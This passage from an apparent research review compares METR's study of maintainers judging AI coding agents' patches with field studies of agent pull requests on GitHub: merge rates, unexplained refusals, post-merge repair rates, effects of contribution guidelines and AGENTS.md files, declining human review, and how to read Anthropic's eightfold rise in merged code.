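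Those figures are much closer to METR's. Before any adjustment, METR's maintainers accepted about 40% of the agents' passing patches. The human figure is lower than METR's 68% baseline, as one would expect if METR's golden patches had already benefited from review. When the study holds Claude Code and humans to the same one-commit standard, Claude Code reaches 86% of the human rate, while METR's agents reached nearly 60% of METR's human baseline. But commit counts are a crude measure, because developers can edit an agent's code before the first commit and can add later commits without a reviewer asking for them.

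Review is also often light. Li and colleagues found no explicit review on 58% of agent pull requests and 75% of human ones in the popular projects they studied. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, half of the merged Claude Code pull requests took about 75 minutes or less to merge. That study included projects with as few as ten stars, and in a small project, the person who ran the agent may also be the person who merges the code.

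Acceptance depends heavily on the project's history with agents. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the merge rate rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the project, and ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how often the project had merged other agent pull requests. The study did not detect any such difference in the fixes' tests or measurements. Trust may explain the pattern, but teams may also get better with practice at writing prompts and checking agents' code, as *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests.

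These results are compatible with METR's finding. METR measured how much of an agent's unaided output maintainers would accept, while the live studies measure how often maintainers accept output that people chose to submit and had often improved first.

### Most refusals come without a reason

Live projects give much poorer evidence than METR's study about why maintainers refuse agents' code. METR required an explanation for every decision, but a maintainer on GitHub can close a pull request without giving a reason. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, this happened with 59 of the 92 Claude Code pull requests that projects refused. In 11 other cases the project team had chosen another solution, five pull requests existed only to trigger automatic checks, and only four had a recorded technical fault.

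Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined a larger sample from projects with at least 500 stars. They started with 9,799 agent pull requests that had human comments, of which projects had merged 63%, and read 353 of the refused ones closely:

- In 35.7%, there was clear evidence that the agent had failed, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the code did not work.
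- In 31.2%, the cause lay in the workflow, for instance because the pull request duplicated another or had gone inactive.
- In 33.1%, they found no reason at all.

If the unexplained refusals resembled the explained ones, a little over half of all refusals would be the agents' fault. They may differ, because maintainers have little reason to write a careful reply to a patch they find hopeless. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which functional failures were the main problem among refused pull requests with review comments.

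Maintainers rarely express open hostility to AI in writing when they refuse a pull request. Watanabe and colleagues found one refusal that cited a lack of confidence in AI-generated code. Barrak and colleagues read 60 refused agent pull requests, of which four were closed explicitly over an agent having done the work. Maintainers may keep such objections to themselves, so these counts are minimums.

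Refusals appear to reflect code quality to some extent. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran 30 performance fixes that projects had merged and some that projects had refused. Eighteen of the 30 merged fixes met the study's standard, while six of the 23 refused fixes that ran delivered the speed-up they claimed. The researchers chose the two groups differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Faults that appear after the merge

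Some of the kinds of faults that METR's maintainers caught in review also reach live projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked later pull requests that repaired a specific fault in code merged during the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.7% of merged agent pull requests needed such a repair, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

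Both rates are low, but they leave out faults that nobody found or fixed within a month, as well as awkward code that works. Agents opened about 70% of the repairs to their own faulty code.

Light review may make the problem worse. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed agents' code in 182 projects. The maintenance burden of a project's agent code was about 6% higher for each 10-point increase in its share of unreviewed pull requests. This is a correlation, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

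### Whether project guidelines help

METR suggested that better instructions could remove many of the maintainers' objections. In the closest test of this idea, *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned the written contribution rules of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified into 823 automatic checks. One Django rule, for example, requires `assertIs` in tests that check whether a value is true or false. An agent that used `assertTrue` instead passed the whole test suite but broke the rule.

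Four models, each run in two harnesses, attempted all 500 tasks under two conditions. The agent was given either the web address of the project's rules with an instruction to read them, or a file containing the rules already extracted. The table shows results averaged across the two harnesses.

| | Web address only | Rules in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed the benchmark's tests | 83% | 82% |
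| All applicable rules followed | 57% | 66% |
| Rules on commits | 62% | 89% |
| Rules on code quality | 41% | 55% |
| Rules on documentation | 62% | 62% |
| Rules on AI-assisted contributions | 18% | 29% |

Guidelines helped, but agents still broke about a third of the rules that applied. Much of the improvement probably came simply from agents reading the rules. When agents had only the address of the guidelines, they tried to open them in 29% of runs and got text from them in 13%. With the file, GPT-5.6 Luna's compliance rose by 12 to 16 points. Kimi K2.5 gained only one point in the harness where it opened the file in fewer than half of its runs.

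Compliance rates don't measure how often maintainers would merge the code. About half of the violations in successful runs concerned the agent's working steps, such as failing to run the tests before committing, which a maintainer reading the patch might never notice. Many of the checks also only approximate the written rule, and two engineers who inspected 150 of them accepted 87%. Violations of code-quality rules fell by about a quarter, which is the result most relevant to the rejections in METR's study. It supports the idea that instructions would fix some quality objections, but not that they would fix most.

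Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested context files, which many projects now include to tell agents how the code is organized and how to work on it. On 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects, developer-written files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Model-generated files lowered it slightly. The agents followed the instructions and so explored and tested more, but the generated files raised the average cost by 20% or more.

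Both experiments found that guidelines hardly change how many tests an agent passes. METR's suggestion mainly concerned the faults that tests miss, so this finding does not count against it. Neither experiment asked maintainers to judge the patches, so they cannot show how many rejections the guidelines would reverse.

### Whether review comments help

Agents working in live projects can sometimes repair their work after feedback. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged agent pull requests. In 28 of them, a reviewer commented and the agent alone made the revisions. In another 28, the reviewer changed the code directly. The comments and edits commonly dealt with missing tests, build settings or project conventions rather than core functionality. Of the remaining pull requests, 288 had no visible round of feedback before they were merged.

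The revisions in Watanabe and colleagues' study look more like METR's list of complaints. Of the 214 merged Claude Code pull requests with later commits, 48% received bug fixes, 29% documentation changes, 27% restructuring and 23% style corrections. Claude helped write the later commits in 41% of these pull requests, so developers corrected the agent's work both by hand and with the agent itself.

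These cases show that feedback can make a patch acceptable, but they can't give a success rate because they include only pull requests that were eventually merged. A fair test would return comments on every rejected patch and have the maintainer review the revision. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes part of such a test, in which a coding agent revises a patch using an automated reviewer's comments, and the result is checked with tests derived from human review comments. Passing those tests would not establish that a maintainer would merge the revised code.

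### The work left to reviewers

Feedback takes reviewers' time, and the number of patches needing it has grown quickly. *AIDev* (2026) reports that its dataset had doubled to 932,791 pull requests by its early 2026 release, and *Merged, Not Measured* used a later version with 2.7 million. In Barrak and colleagues' infrastructure projects, agents opened fewer than 100 pull requests a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026. The median silent agent pull request changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for a human one. Li and colleagues describe one developer who submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 without agents in three years.

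None of these studies measured how long reviewers spent on each patch. Time to merge is a poor substitute, since a pull request can wait for days and then receive two minutes of attention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merged agent pull requests faster than human ones in every month it examined. This could mean that the agent pull requests were easier to review or that reviewers looked at them less closely.

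The same study found that the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human figure. Much of the review is automated, however. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which compared agent and human pull requests within the same projects, found that about 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but in most of those only AI systems had commented. People took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. A quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on human ones.

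*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found that reviewers are writing fewer comments per line of code in open-source projects used in AI research. By June 2026, pull requests with traces of AI received 36% as many reviewer comments per thousand lines as all pull requests had in early 2024. Pull requests without such traces received 46% as many. Some of those may also contain AI-written code, but the drop suggests that reviewers have less time for everyone's work.

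Projects have responded with written rules on AI use. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes contributing guides that state whether AI assistance is allowed, whether contributors must disclose it and how much a person must be involved. Dang and colleagues found such rules in 11 of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Django, for instance, requires contributors to disclose which AI tools they used and what each one did.

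Agents follow these rules less often than any other kind that Dang and colleagues tested, even when given the text. A patch can therefore pass the benchmark and suit a reviewer's taste but still break the project's rules because the agent left out a disclosure. The person submitting the patch could add the disclosure in a sentence, so this is one of the easier failures to fix.

### Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code

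Companies sometimes cite how much code they merge as a sign of AI's effect. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR researcher Thomas Kwa inferred a much smaller productivity gain from this figure in a July note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. By METR's summary, he argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

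Eight times the code need not bring eight times the value, because people usually do the most valuable work first. Suppose, as an illustration, that the value of each additional piece of code falls in proportion to the amount already written. If the old output is worth 1, the new output is worth

1 + ln 8 ≈ 3.1

If the value instead falls with the square of the amount, the new output is worth 1 + (1 − 1/8), or about 1.9. The same count of merged code can therefore mean that useful work doubled or tripled, depending on an assumption that can't be tested from the count. METR's survey of technical workers and Chen and Stratton's study of firms both found a similar gap between the speed or volume of work and its results.

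Anthropic's figure also differs from a merge rate because it counts only the code that was merged, not the attempts that developers threw away or the patches that reviewers sent back. An agent whose patches maintainers usually reject could still produce an eightfold rise if it made enough attempts, but someone would have to do the extra work of sorting through them.
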